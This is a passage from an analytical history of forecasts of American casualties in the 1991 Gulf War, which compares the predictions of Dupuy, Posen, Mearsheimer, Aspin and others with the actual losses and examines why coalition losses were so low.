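| RazzleDazzle | Leavenworth, with airborne troops closing the border behind the Iraqis | 10–20 | 1,319–1,529 | 6,853–8,053 | 3,717–11,790 |
| Siege | Long bombing and ground raids, then one of the three ground attacks | 10–30 | 564–1,339 | 2,422–6,809 | 1,451–10,479 |

The ground scenarios include casualties from the air campaign. Dupuy said the figures would probably be accurate to within 50 per cent. The published ranges differ slightly from 50 per cent above and below each total, perhaps because he did not apply the margin to casualties from the air campaign.

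The actual 615 casualties were less than half of 1,451, the lowest figure in the range for any ground scenario. Dupuy was right that a frontal attack would cause the most casualties and that a long siege would cause the fewest of any plan using ground troops, but that ranking did not depend on the numbers being accurate.

The total of 615 falls within the forecast for bombing alone only by coincidence. Dupuy's review counted 503 American casualties by mid-March and attributed about 463 of them to the ground war. The remaining 40 or so, from the air campaign and everything else, were about a tenth of the lowest forecast for bombing.

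A margin of 50 per cent either way was very narrow for this kind of forecast, because it makes the highest likely figure only three times the lowest. Brookings' *Counting Casualties*, written before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, gave a range of about 100 to 5,000 American deaths in a war to overthrow Saddam Hussein. A fifty-fold range is less useful for planning hospital beds, but it reflects more realistically how much forecasters knew.

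Dupuy did better as a strategist. He recommended starting with the air campaign, moving to Siege if that failed, and finishing with RazzleDazzle. The coalition's actual plan was similar, with a long air campaign followed by a wide sweep through the western desert. The book also argued that ground troops would almost certainly lose fewer men if they attacked after a siege instead of at the start of the war. But the Dupuy Institute points out that Dupuy never published a casualty estimate for this combination of plans, which was the scenario most like the real war.

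### The different versions of Dupuy's forecast

Writers who assess Dupuy's accuracy have used very different figures as his forecast. The last column compares each one with the 615 casualties of the whole war:

| Version | Killed | Total casualties | Multiple of actual casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| December testimony on an enveloping attack, according to Aspin | 1,500 | 9,000 | 15 |
| December testimony, according to Anderson | under 500 | under 2,000 | up to 3 |
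| Preferred scenario, according to Dupuy's review | 1,154 | 5,759 | 9 |
| January book, according to Anderson | 590 | 3,337 | 5 |
| January book, reduced to five days, according to Anderson | 97 | 540 | 0.9 |

The two versions of the testimony are hard to reconcile. Aspin, who chaired the committee that heard Dupuy, reported three estimates less than a month later: 1,800 casualties for an air campaign, 9,000 for an attack that enveloped the Iraqi positions, and 18,000 for a frontal attack. Anderson's figure of under 2,000 is close to the estimate for the air campaign, so a later writer may have mistaken that estimate for a forecast of the whole war. Aspin's account is better evidence because he wrote it before anyone knew the result.

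Dupuy also lowered his casualty estimates between the testimony and the book, from 18,000 to about 11,000 for a frontal attack and from 1,800 to at most 630 for bombing alone. His estimate of deaths from bombing hardly changed, but in January he expected one man wounded for each man killed, instead of five.

In the book, 5,759 and 3,337 both fall within the total given for Siege, which covers several possible lengths and kinds of attack. Dupuy called the higher figure his preferred scenario, so it seems fair to judge him by it, and by that figure he was wrong by a factor of nine. Using the lower figure reduces the error to a factor of five, although the model's prediction is unchanged.

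Anderson's lower figure of 540 casualties comes from taking Dupuy's original forecast, which was for a war of 30 to 42 days, and cutting it to five days once the length of the ground war was known. Anderson compares the 540 with 519 actual casualties and finds an error of only 4 per cent. Dupuy's admirers also praise him for predicting a war of about 42 days, but he can't have credit for both predictions, because the 540 figure assumes a five-day war.

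### Why the recalculated figure was not a prediction

In the March review, Dupuy made his own correction by changing three inputs to reflect what he had learned about the effects of the bombing, the surprise of the Iraqis and the quality of their army. He then recalculated American losses in the ground war as 79 killed and 417 wounded, or 496 casualties. He estimated the actual losses at 95 killed and 368 wounded, but added these up as 423 and reported that his new figure was 17 per cent too high. The correct sum is 463, so his figure was only 7 per cent too high.

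The close match is weak evidence for the model, because Dupuy knew the answer when he changed the inputs. All three changes lowered the forecast. As with 73 Easting, someone who knows the losses in a battle can usually find a multiplier that reproduces them. Dupuy left the details of the calculation out of the review but offered to supply them on request, and the Dupuy Institute says it can't assess the result without them.

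Dupuy could have made one of the changes before the war. His recalculation used the value for Iraqi effectiveness that he had derived from the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, so his original forecast had evidently rated the Iraqis more highly. Aspin reported that President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt still had a very low opinion of the Iraqi military because of its performance in 1973. If Dupuy had used the 1973 value in January, the lower forecast would have been evidence for the model.

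After the bombing started but before the ground attack, he said publicly that his casualty estimates were probably too high. By his own account, he also predicted on television and radio during the war that it would be over before the end of February. Both predictions were right, although they drew on news of the bombing as well as on the model.

### Posen's loss rates from earlier wars

Posen's forecast of November 1990 was simpler. He expected the coalition to win control of the air quickly and then make a frontal attack lasting about 20 days. Using Allied losses in Normandy in 1944 and Israeli losses in 1967 and 1973 as a rough guide, he estimated 4,000 American casualties, including 1,000 dead, and 10,000 casualties at worst. Dupuy later claimed that nobody else had come as close as he had, but Posen's estimate of 4,000 was lower than the 5,759 in Dupuy's preferred scenario.

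Posen's error came more from overestimating the length of the ground war than from overestimating the daily casualty rate. He forecast 4,000 American casualties over 20 days, or 200 a day. On Dupuy's figures, the United States had about 110 a day in the ground war, so Posen's daily rate was less than twice the actual one. But he expected the ground war to last nearly five times as long as it did. At the actual rate, 20 days of fighting would have caused about 2,200 American casualties.

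The two errors had a common cause, since a collapsing army inflicts fewer losses each day and stops fighting sooner. But the comparison shows that a forecast with a reasonable daily loss rate could still have a total that was much too high. Posen's rate of 200 casualties a day was already optimistic by past standards. It equals 1.3 per 1,000 for the roughly 150,000 soldiers in the American divisions, while Kuhn's research for the Pentagon had found about 3 per 1,000 in the most successful offensives before 1991.

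The choice of wars accounts for much of the gap between Posen's best and worst cases. Biddle's figures for tank losses show how much such examples can differ. In July 1944, a German force with 230 tanks destroyed 500 British and Canadian tanks in a single operation in Normandy, more than two for each of its own. In 1967, Arab armies with 2,250 tanks destroyed about 300 Israeli tanks, roughly one for every seven or eight of their own. A forecaster who expected the Iraqis to fight like the Germans would therefore predict about 16 times as many coalition tank losses as one who expected them to fight like the Arab armies.

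By December Posen was leaning towards the Israeli example. He told Aspin's committee that with control of the air and "some combination of surprise, skill, and luck" the campaign could go as well as Israel's had in 1967. The United States would then have fewer than 1,000 dead and 3,000 to 4,000 wounded. This was the most favourable of his three cases and turned out to be the closest, but its forecast was still too high because the coalition's loss rate was below that of all three wars.

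### Cioffi-Revilla's forecast from great-power wars

In November 1990, Claudio Cioffi-Revilla, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, set out to predict how many combatants would die on both sides. In *On the Likely Magnitude, Extent, and Duration of an Iraq-UN War* (Cioffi-Revilla, 1991), he fitted mathematical models to data on past wars between states that involved great powers. He predicted a magnitude, defined as the common logarithm of combatant deaths, of between 5 and about 6, which meant at least 100,000 deaths and perhaps a million.

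He stated exactly what would prove the forecast wrong, which few other forecasters did. He also wrote that the forecast was "scientifically unlikely" to fail, because his models were simple, fitted the data well and gave similar results for different periods of history. He contrasted them on this last point with Lanchester-type models.

The forecast was wrong on the best evidence available now. A toll of several thousand to about 25,000 Iraqi soldiers gives a magnitude between roughly 3.7 and 4.4, so the forecast minimum of 100,000 deaths was at least four times too high. The forecast was precise enough to test, but it was difficult to check without a count of the dead. In the weeks after the ceasefire it would have seemed correct, because the Defense Intelligence Agency tentatively estimated 100,000 Iraqi dead.

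Cioffi-Revilla's statistical fit was good, but that did not show he had chosen the right wars. A war with Iraq met his definition because the United States was a great power. But the deadliest wars in that group are those in which great powers fought each other, and Iraq was not a great power. Its opponents could bomb it for weeks while it had little means of striking back. His data, from the Correlates of War Project, also leave out interstate conflicts with fewer than about 1,000 battle deaths, so they can't be used on their own to estimate how often a confrontation ends with almost no fighting.

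The group also contained wars much more like the one he was trying to predict. Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956, and Britain fought Argentina over the Falkland Islands in 1982. Each war killed a few thousand combatants at most. A model fitted to the whole group has to allow a real chance of another war like these, so it is hard to justify calling a toll below 100,000 unlikely without some reason to think that the Gulf War would resemble the larger wars.

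The answer depended heavily on which wars counted as similar. Iraq's war with Iran killed more than 100,000 Iraqi soldiers, so it would have supported his prediction. The Six-Day War of 1967 was a short desert war in which one side controlled the air, and by most estimates it killed fewer than 20,000 combatants, a magnitude of little more than 4. It did not qualify for his group because no great power fought in it.

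## Forecasts from judgement, and how all the forecasts compare

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, forecast the ground war without a model or a database of past wars. On 15 January 1991, two days before the bombing began, he wrote in the Chicago Tribune that the coalition would beat the Iraqis in a week or less, with fewer than 1,000 Americans killed. Politicians, retired officers and commentators also relied on judgement, and their forecasts included some of the lowest and highest.

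### Mearsheimer's forecast

According to The Seattle Times' *Prophets And Losses* (1991), the Tribune article said that American forces would "clobber" the Iraqis and reach Kuwait City a day or two after the ground war began. Coalition troops reached it on 26 February, two days after the ground attack started. Mearsheimer repeated the forecast and gave his reasons in *Liberation in Less Than a Week*, published in the New York Times on 8 February 1991.

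The February forecast was easier to make than the January one because the coalition had by then been bombing for three weeks, Iraq's best aircraft had fled to Iran, and the battle of Khafji had shown how Iraqi armour fared on the move. Mearsheimer cited the last two of these developments. But his upper limits for the war's length and the number of deaths had hardly changed since January, so he deserves most of the credit for the forecast he made then, in the Tribune. The Dupuy Institute notes that in January he, like everyone else, had not foreseen such a long air campaign.

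Mearsheimer began with training. He thought the Iraqis fought well from fortified positions but were inept in mobile tank battles, for which the US Army had been preparing for 40 years. He was right about the tank battles. At Medina Ridge, by Biddle's account, an American brigade destroyed the Iraqi armour in front of it in 40 minutes and killed 340 Iraqis without suffering a casualty. But he overestimated how well the Iraqis would defend their fortifications, since most of the conscripts holding them surrendered.

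He also argued that the American M1A1 tank had better armour and gunnery than Iraq's best tank, the T-72, and could fight well at night. VII Corps, the main force in the left hook, destroyed as many as 1,350 Iraqi tanks and lost no more than 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire. But the Marines, who mostly had M60A1 tanks from the 1960s, lost fewer tanks than the Army did, so the M1A1 can't be the whole reason for the low losses.

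Mearsheimer expected air power to devastate Iraqi troops in the open and make it hard for reserves to reach the breakthrough. He was only partly right, because the Republican Guard's Tawakalna Division moved into a new blocking position on 24 February, the day the ground attack began, and could still fight there two days later.

His last reason was how Iraq had deployed its army. About 14 infantry divisions were spread thinly along Kuwait's coast and its border with Saudi Arabia, with about six armoured and mechanised divisions behind them in central Kuwait. He thought the Americans would concentrate on a 20-mile stretch of that border, break through within half a day and drive past the reserves to cut their supply lines. The Iraqis left behind would then have to surrender or face hunger and air attack.

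The coalition's main force went around the western end of the line instead. The forecast's mistake about the route made little difference to its accuracy, because the Marines who attacked across the Kuwaiti border also advanced quickly with few losses.

His mistake about the Republican Guard was more serious. He expected the Guard to stay in southern Iraq and out of the fighting, so that the breakthrough would probably be the only large ground battle. He concluded that American casualties should be low because most of the Iraqi army would be defeated without being fought directly. Much of the Guard did stay in southern Iraq, but the left hook brought American armour to it. Guard and regular army divisions fought VII Corps for some 41 hours in the heaviest fighting of the ground war, yet the corps lost only 47 dead and 192 wounded. Mearsheimer's argument about training and tanks therefore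 explains his success better than his argument that the two armies would hardly meet.

"Fewer than 1,000" is also an upper limit, so 10 deaths would have satisfied it as well as 990. The United States had about three wounded for every soldier killed in action, and at that ratio 1,000 deaths would have meant about 4,200 casualties. This is close to the 4,000 that Barry Posen estimated in November from the loss rates of earlier wars. Posen's most favourable case in December had the same limit of 1,000 deaths, but he thought only that losses "could conceivably" stay below it, while Mearsheimer thought they "probably" would.

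### Other forecasts from judgement

Aspin gave his own forecast on 8 January, after his committee had heard from Posen, Trevor Dupuy and a series of retired officers. He described three possible outcomes:

- In a "bloodless" victory, bombing alone would force Iraq out of Kuwait, with very light American casualties.
- In a rapid victory, ground troops would retake Kuwait in less than a month. The United States would have 3,000 to 5,000 casualties, including 500 to 1,000 or so dead.
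- In a "bloody" victory, the ground war would last several months and cost 10,000 to 20,000 American casualties.

Aspin called the prospects of a rapid victory "high" and the chances of the other two small. He was right about the sequence of the campaign and the quick result, but even his lower casualty figure was almost five times too high. He forecast very light casualties only in his scenario without a ground war.

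One of the retired officers, General William DePuy, gave the committee no number. He said that if the American attacks were quick and devastating, word would get around and Iraq's second- and third-class troops would begin to fade away, but that if the attacks failed, the Iraqis would still be there the next morning.

Some forecasters were much gloomier. Edward Luttwak of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, told the Senate in November that thousands of Americans would die in a ground invasion. The Center for Defense Information, a group critical of the Pentagon, predicted 10,000 Americans killed and 35,000 wounded in a drive to Baghdad. One run of the military's own war game had produced the same figures, so the group may have been repeating them. The coalition never marched on Baghdad, so nobody can test this forecast against the result.

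Hardly anyone predicted that the coalition would lose. An unnamed American general came closest, telling the Washington Post on 13 January that many people would die and that "it's not inconceivable we could lose". At the other extreme, Pipes wrote before the war, in *US War Aims in Iraq*, that the odds had rarely been "so lopsided in advance". He pointed to Iraq's isolation, exhausted troops and inferior technology, but did not estimate how many soldiers the coalition would lose.

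Governments also differed in their confidence. *Lessons of the Gulf War* (Freedman, 1993) describes the British as the most relaxed members of the coalition, largely because victory in the Falklands had confirmed their self-confidence. Saddam Hussein had told the American ambassador that the United States could not accept 10,000 dead in a single battle.

The forecast closest to the actual number of casualties came from a psychic. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Project 91002 Summary Report* (1991) is among the records of Stargate, a government programme that used people with supposed psychic powers to gather intelligence. On 7 January, an informant identified only as Source 025 predicted 700 to 2,000 American casualties. The lower figure is 14 per cent above the actual 615.

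The same informant predicted that the war would begin in February and last two to three months, and that Iraq would have a new leader by April. The war began in January and lasted six weeks, and Saddam stayed in power. The agency had also consulted at least one other source and commissioned earlier predictions in the autumn. When enough people guess, somebody is likely to come close, so an accurate number doesn't show that the person who gave it knew anything.

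### The forecasts compared

The table shows each forecast of American deaths as a multiple of the 148 killed in action, and each forecast of casualties as a multiple of 615. It has no column for the winner because everyone listed who named one chose the coalition. Durations are for the ground war unless otherwise noted.

| Date | Forecaster | Method | Duration | Deaths (multiple of actual) | Casualties (multiple of actual) |
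|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early September 1990 | Joint Chiefs and National Security Council, according to the press | Computer war games, reportedly | not given | not given | 20,000–30,000 (33–49) |
| November 1990 | Posen | Loss rates from past wars | 20 days | 1,000 (7) | 4,000 (7), at worst 10,000 (16) |
| December 1990 | Epstein | Combat model | 15–21 days | 1,049–4,136 (7–28) | 3,344–16,059 (5–26) |
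| December 1990 | Dupuy, for an enveloping attack | Combat model | 33 days for the campaign | 1,500 (10) | 9,000 (15) |
| December 1990 | Central Command's medical staff | Planning figure | not given | 7,000 (47) | 20,000 (33) |
| 7 January 1991 | Source 025 | Psychic | 2–3 months for the war | not given | 700–2,000 (1.1–3.3) |
| 8 January 1991 | Aspin, rapid victory | Judgement after hearings | under a month | 500–1,000 (3–7) | 3,000–5,000 (5–8) |
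| 13 January 1991 | Dupuy, preferred scenario | Combat model | 10–14 days | 1,154 (8) | 5,759 (9) |
| 15 January 1991 | Mearsheimer | Judgement | a week or less | under 1,000 (at most 7) | not given |
| 8 February 1991 | Mearsheimer | Judgement, after three weeks of bombing | under a week | under 1,000 (at most 7) | not given |
| Mid-February 1991 | Army Personnel Command | Planning figure | first five days only | not given | 20,000 (33) |
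| Result | | | just over 4 days | 148 | 615 |

The forecasts in this table differ more between outsiders and official planners than between methods. Posen's simple loss rates, Dupuy's preferred scenario and Aspin's judgement all gave between 3,000 and 6,000 casualties, while the official planners' figures were at least 33 times too high.

Forecasts of duration were generally better than forecasts of losses. Posen forecast 20 days, about five times the actual length of the ground war. Epstein forecast 15 to 21 days, roughly four to five times the actual length, and Dupuy forecast 10 to 14 days, about three times. According to Anderson, Third Army expected the whole war to take six months, about four times its actual length.

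Claudio Cioffi-Revilla's forecast of at least 100,000 dead isn't in the table because it covered deaths on both sides. According to Moul (1994), in *Predicting the Severity of Great Power War from Its Extent*, the forecast ranged from 100,000 dead if four states fought to about a million if ten did. Pipes counted forces from 27 countries on the coalition's side and took this as a reason to expect an easy victory, but in Cioffi-Revilla's model more allies meant more deaths.

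Biddle gives the best-known summary of the published forecasts. He writes that the most accurate was too high by a factor of three, the next by a factor of six, and most by a factor of more than ten. He doesn't identify the two most accurate, but the factors fit forecasts of deaths better than forecasts of casualties. Aspin's minimum of 500 deaths was 3.4 times too high, and an estimate of 1,000 would have been nearly seven times too high. Biddle's examples come from the congressional hearings and two press reports, and don't include either of Mearsheimer's articles. Mearsheimer's forecast was an upper limit that proved correct, so it doesn't fit easily into a tally of overestimates.

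Biddle's claim that most forecasts were more than ten times too high depends on the figures used. Epstein's casualty range runs from 5 to 26 times the actual number, so the bottom of his range fits the claim poorly, at less than ten times too high, while the middle is more than ten times too high. Biddle also writes that some official projections were reportedly more than 200 times too high. This may come from newspaper columns that apparently mistook a forecast of 30,000 casualties for one of 30,000 deaths, which would be 203 times too high. As a forecast of casualties, 30,000 was 49 times too high.

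### What one war can show about a forecaster

Apart from Mearsheimer's upper limit, every estimate of American losses in the table was too high. This suggests that the forecasters shared assumptions, because independent mistakes should have made some estimates too low. Most believed that Iraq had about half a million soldiers in the theatre and that many of them would fight. Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at Brookings, says that many outside analysts also used models and databases developed for a war between NATO and the Soviet bloc. Ten forecasts that share assumptions are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones, both for the view that Iraq was dangerous and for judging which method works best.

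The forecasters also had similar memories of recent wars. Freedman writes that Americans still had Vietnam much in mind, that their intervention in Lebanon had ended in humiliation, and that Grenada and Panama had left doubts about the professionalism of their forces. A Pentagon official gave The Seattle Times a similar explanation, saying that anyone who had followed press coverage of the American military for ten years would have thought its weapons didn't work.

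Caution also pushed the numbers up. General Powell told Aspin's committee he hoped President Mubarak's low opinion of the Iraqi army was right, but that "we don't have to take a chance on underestimating the enemy". This was a sensible rule for deciding how many troops to send, but forecasts that follow it will usually be too high.

Hardly any forecasters gave a probability, so it is difficult to say who was wrong. John Mueller, who later argued that the Iraqi army had barely fought, warned in the New York Times on 19 January that it might trap the Americans in house-to-house fighting in Kuwait City. He told The Seattle Times afterwards that the chance of an ugly war had been high enough that he did not want to take the risk. The easy victory doesn't refute that, because if he had put the chance at 20 per cent, he should still have expected an easy victory four times out of five.

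Probabilities also affect what a single number means. Suppose that Aspin had given his rapid victory a 75 per cent chance, the bloodless one 10 per cent and the bloody one 15 per cent. With 4,000, 200 and 15,000 casualties respectively, the average is:

(0.75 × 4,000) + (0.10 × 200) + (0.15 × 15,000) = 5,270

The average is higher than the figure for the most likely outcome, and more than two fifths of the average comes from the unlikely bloody campaign. A forecaster who reported an average would therefore have given a higher number than one who reported a best guess, even if they agreed on every probability. Forecasters rarely said whether their published figures were averages or best guesses.

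Some forecasters were not trying to be accurate. Luttwak told The Seattle Times that he never intended to give his real estimate of casualties, because he wanted the military to rely on air power instead of a ground attack. He explained that an advocate offers a forecast only when it helps his case. His testimony is therefore poor evidence of how well he understood the Iraqi army.

Epstein blamed his model's assumptions. The Iraqis had not resisted, he said, and "if war doesn't happen, the model doesn't apply". But whether the enemy will resist is one of the main things a casualty forecast has to allow for. The excuse also fails for the Republican Guard, which did resist. At 73 Easting the Tawakalna Division even counterattacked after losing its positions, yet American losses there were tiny.

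Others claimed more credit than they had earned. Dupuy told The Seattle Times that everything was turning out exactly as he had said it would, but the newspaper pointed out that he had predicted at least 1,300 American deaths. He was right that Iraq would not use chemical weapons. But when he claimed that March to have been the most accurate forecaster, he overlooked Mearsheimer, who had published a better forecast twice. Mearsheimer's own boast, "I called this one", was fairer, though he had been wrong about the Republican Guard.

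Forecasters can also get more credit as time passes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Les Aspin Was Dead Right* (2012) praised Aspin for predicting a swift campaign with relatively few casualties. He did predict both, but his casualty figures were five to eight times too high, which the headline doesn't reflect.

The Dupuy Institute has been more modest about its founder's record. It likes to claim three correct predictions out of three, for the Gulf, Bosnia and the later war in Iraq, but points out that someone with an even chance of being right each time would get all three right 12.5 per cent of the time. If each prediction was easy enough to have a two-thirds chance of being right, the figure rises to 30 per cent. Both calculations generously count the Gulf forecast as correct, although its casualty estimate was nine times too high.

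Judging a forecaster properly requires many forecasts. Anderson cites the political scientist Philip Tetlock, whose research on political and economic forecasts found the average expert roughly as accurate as a "dart-throwing chimpanzee". Tetlock's result is about experts in general, so it doesn't show who was skilled or lucky in 1991. Anderson uses it to support numerical methods over judgement, but his own study compares only Third Army's forecast with Dupuy's. Including Mearsheimer's forecast would have made the case for numerical methods look weaker, although one success doesn't prove that judgement is better.

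### Whether the estimates were still useful

In January 2003, when the United States was considering another war with Iraq, O'Hanlon defended the outside analysts of 1990. He wrote that virtually all their estimates were too high but generally more accurate than the Pentagon's. He considered the estimates "still useful" because virtually all the analysts had correctly predicted a short, decisive war with far fewer American casualties than Korea or Vietnam.

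How persuasive this is depends on what the estimates were for. They were poor guides to how many hospital beds would be needed, and a comparison with Vietnam is a lenient test. But expressing an error as a multiple can make it look larger than it was in practice, because the actual losses were so small. Posen's 4,000 casualties would have been about 0.7 per cent of the 540,000 Americans in the Gulf, compared with an actual figure of about 0.1 per cent. Someone deciding whether to go to war might well have made the same choice with either number.

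A claim was circulating in Congress that 14 weeks of fighting might kill more Americans than had died in battle in Vietnam, and anyone who believed it would have found the choice much harder. After weighing the outside estimates from Dupuy and Posen, Aspin answered that fear by telling members there was little risk of another Vietnam. He said they should vote to authorise force if all else failed.

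## Why the coalition lost so few soldiers

Iraqi troops in the Kuwait theatre directly killed no more than 54 of the 146 Americans who died in action. Mueller gets this figure by subtracting at least 35 deaths from friendly fire, 28 from a missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, and 29 from unexploded munitions, including 11 from the coalition's own. The 54 include airmen whom Iraqi gunners shot down, so Iraqi troops killed even fewer in ground combat.

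Forecasters had overestimated how many Iraqi soldiers there were and how many would fight, but those mistakes don't fully explain the coalition's low losses. Several Republican Guard and army divisions fought from prepared positions with hundreds of tanks, yet killed very few coalition soldiers. The best-recorded example is the battle of 73 Easting, the source of the 95 to 1 advantage in the Lanchester calculation.

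### The battle of 73 Easting

On the afternoon of 26 February the 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment was moving east ahead of VII Corps to find the Republican Guard, so that the corps commander would know where to send the heavier divisions following the regiment. A sandstorm kept the regiment's helicopters on the ground for much of the day. Three of the regiment's troops, units of 20 to 30 armoured vehicles each, ran into the 18th Brigade of the Tawakalna Division.

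One of the three, Eagle Troop, had nine M1A1 tanks and twelve Bradleys, which are lightly armoured vehicles with a cannon and anti-tank missiles. Its commander, Captain H. R. McMaster, described the battle 25 years later in *Eagle Troop at the Battle of 73 Easting*, published in The Strategy Bridge.

McMaster thought the Iraqi defence was "fundamentally sound". The Iraqi commander, a Major Mohammed, had taken a US Army infantry course at Fort Benning, Georgia, and his men had trained on this ground. He didn't know about the Americans' satellite navigation, so he assumed they would have to follow a road to avoid getting lost. He fortified a village on the road and, expecting the Americans to go round it, laid minefields on either side. About 40 tanks and 16 infantry fighting vehicles waited about 1,000 metres behind a low ridge, where they could fire at the Americans coming over it. Another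 18 T-72s were in reserve about three kilometres further east.

First contact came at 4.07 p.m., when a Bradley drove onto an Iraqi observation bunker. Guns in the village opened fire, and all nine tanks answered with high-explosive shells. McMaster then put his tanks in front of the Bradleys and crossed the ridge, where he saw eight T-72s at close range. His gunner destroyed three with three shots in less than ten seconds. Within about a minute the troop had set fire to everything in range. McMaster's driver steered through a minefield without stopping, and the Bradleys followed in the tanks' tracks. Iraqi tanks fired only four main-gun rounds at the troop during the assault.

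McMaster had orders to stop at an earlier map line, the 70 Easting. He kept going because a halt would have let the Iraqis recover, and he caught the reserve tanks just as they were starting to move. Eagle Troop had no casualties. It destroyed about 75 armoured vehicles in 23 minutes by McMaster's account, and 69 in about 40 minutes by Biddle's.

The other two American troops also attacked. After dark the Iraqis counterattacked the northernmost one in several waves, with infantry on foot, and lost heavily. By the end the three troops had destroyed 113 armoured vehicles. Iraqi fire had destroyed one Bradley and killed one of its crew.

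The Iraqi brigade fought back. American crews heard small-arms fire hitting their vehicles, so Iraqi soldiers were still firing with tanks only a few hundred metres away. Some infantry hid until the Americans had driven past, then fired anti-tank rockets at them from behind. McMaster's scouts saw others raise their hands in surrender and then pick up their weapons again. Another Iraqi battalion, close enough to hear the battle, had hours to leave or surrender but stayed, and the Americans destroyed it after midnight. More than 200 Iraqis surrendered, but most did so only after losing their vehicles.

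### Air power

Most early explanations of the low losses credited the coalition's strengths, above all its bombing. There is good evidence that the bombing mattered. By 24 February, air attacks had destroyed a large share of Iraq's tanks and guns, and tens of thousands of Iraqi soldiers had deserted. Without the 38 days of air attack, the Iraqi army would surely have killed more coalition soldiers.

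Bombing does not easily explain the coalition's low losses, because much of the Iraqi army survived it. Biddle puts the Republican Guard's tank losses from bombing at less than 24 per cent. He estimates that the five divisions known to have resisted VII Corps still had at least 600 tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles. That was more tanks than Germany had in Normandy in mid-1944. The Iraqi vehicles had driven to new positions only a few days before they fought, which shows that they still had crews.

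Biddle compares these divisions with the Arab armies of 1967, which destroyed one Israeli tank for every seven or eight of their own that they lost. At that rate, 1,200 Iraqi vehicles would have destroyed about 160 coalition vehicles. The coalition lost 15 tanks and perhaps 25 other armoured vehicles. Even if no other Iraqis resisted, the crews of those 1,200 vehicles were only a quarter as effective as the losing side in 1967. If all 4,100 vehicles that survived the bombing resisted, they were about one fourteenth as effective.

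The comparison is crude because it mixes tanks with troop carriers and ignores other weapons, but it gives a rough idea of how much of the coalition's low losses air power does not explain. Bombing and desertion greatly reduced the number of Iraqis who fought, and something else made those who did fight at most a quarter as dangerous as a defeated army of the 1960s.

### Better tanks and sights

The American M1A1 tank had a thermal sight, which detects heat, so it worked at night and through dust. Its gun stayed on target while the tank was moving, and could destroy an enemy tank 3,000 metres away with the first shot. Mueller puts the range of the best Iraqi tanks at perhaps 1,500 metres. The gap was even wider in a sandstorm, because Iraqi gunners had to aim at what they could see with the naked eye.

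If this technology was the main cause, coalition troops without it should have suffered much more. The Marines did not, even though they used older M60A1 tanks. Most of their tanks had no thermal sights, and thinly armoured wheeled vehicles did some of their heaviest fighting. The Army's thousands of Bradleys and the hundreds of similar British Warriors also fought at close range with few losses.

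Biddle's other evidence comes from the Army's National Training Center in California, where visiting units with M1A1s fight a resident force that plays the enemy with simulated T-72s. In hundreds of these battles, the resident force has nearly always won despite having worse tanks. This shows that a well-trained force can find ways around the M1A1's advantages. A war could turn out differently, because the resident troops know the ground and fight these battles full time, and nobody uses live ammunition.

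### The flanking manoeuvre

The left hook surprised the Iraqis, although they had good reason to expect it. Newspapers and television had discussed a sweep round the open western flank for weeks, and on 11 February Newsweek printed a map that Schwarzkopf thought gave away his whole plan. Iraq still did little or no reconnaissance there. A classified Iraqi history from 1994, which Woods reproduces, contains a map of the armies' positions on 15 February 1991 that omits the coalition's build-up in the west.

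The coalition avoided fighting most of the troops in the Iraqi line by going round it. But the Marines attacked straight through the fortifications with very few losses. Biddle also argues that VII Corps' main battles were frontal assaults, because the Republican Guard had moved to block an advance from the west, the direction the Americans came from.

Accounts of 73 Easting disagree about which way the Iraqi vehicles faced. Defense Media Network describes them as dug in facing south, so that Eagle Troop struck them from the side, while McMaster writes that the Tawakalna Division had turned to face west. *73 Easting Battle Replication* (Christenson and Zirkle 1992), a report on an early computer simulation of the battle, compared a version in which the vehicles had their historical orientation with one in which they faced west. Many of them therefore evidently did not face west in the real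 battle, even if the brigade as a whole was there to stop an attack from that direction. Because a tank's side armour is much thinner than its front armour, the manoeuvre may have contributed more to the result than Biddle allows.

### Numbers and the battle of Medina Ridge

The coalition had more than twice as many troops in the theatre as Iraq when the ground war began. A much larger attacking force can keep its losses down by overwhelming the defenders before they do much damage. It can also attack through the gaps that defenders leave when they have too few troops to cover their front.

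Neither the ratio of attackers to defenders nor the number of defenders per kilometre seems to have decided the largest tank battle of the war. At Medina Ridge, on 27 February, one American brigade attacked one Republican Guard brigade. The two sides were roughly equal, whereas textbooks recommend that an attacker have a three-to-one advantage. The Iraqis also had more troops per kilometre than usual, since they held a front of less than ten kilometres and a Western brigade would normally defend between ten and twenty. The Americans nevertheless destroyed the brigade's armour in 40 minutes without a casualty. In another battle, at 73 Easting, the attackers were outnumbered.

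Iraq's shortages were mostly of men in the infantry, where many divisions were at full strength only on paper. The Republican Guard and the army's armoured divisions had close to their full number of tanks, so their brigades were probably closer to their official strength.

Superior numbers still helped indirectly by letting the coalition attack everywhere at once and keep fresh units behind the leading ones, which may have discouraged Iraqis elsewhere from fighting at all. But they can't explain why an Iraqi brigade with as many vehicles as its attackers hit almost nothing.

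### Iraqi morale and leadership

Mueller thinks the Iraqis had little intention of fighting. He argues that bad leadership and low morale decided the war, and that Iraqi morale had largely collapsed before the bombing began. Many Iraqi commanders expected Saddam Hussein to withdraw from Kuwait at the last moment. The men in the front line were reportedly 70 per cent Shia and 20 per cent Kurdish, and both groups rebelled against Saddam as soon as the war ended. An Iraqi artillery officer told his captors that his men might train for an hour on a busy day.

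Iraq's fortifications were also poor. The trenches were shallow, the wind had uncovered mines, and the Iraqis had marked the safe paths through the minefields with wire. Mueller thinks that a few thousand determined soldiers in Kuwait City, or even a few hundred, could have caused the Americans serious losses. Saddam instead put his army in the desert, where the coalition had the advantage.

Unwillingness to fight is probably the best explanation for how the conscripts on the border behaved. Their statements after capture need some discounting, because prisoners have good reason to tell their captors that they never wanted to fight. But the conscripts surrendered in large numbers, with little or no resistance, which supports what they said.

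The explanation that Iraqi troops barely fought works less well for the Republican Guard. Mueller concedes that the Guard fought "a bit", but points out that three of its battles lasted only 75, 40 and 22 minutes. A battle can be short because the defenders hardly tried, but 73 Easting was short mostly because the attackers destroyed the defenders very quickly.

Biddle also objects more broadly that if Iraqi incompetence explains the lowest loss rate on record, the Iraqis must have been worse, compared with their opponents, than any army before them. He doubts that they were worse than the Italians the British beat in North Africa in 1941, or the Argentine conscripts the Royal Marines fought in 1982. In both cases the winners' loss rate was at least ten times the coalition's. Mueller suggests that Arab armies had always done badly against European-style ones, which makes it harder for him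 to explain why 1991 was so different from 1967.

### How Iraqi mistakes and American weapons combined

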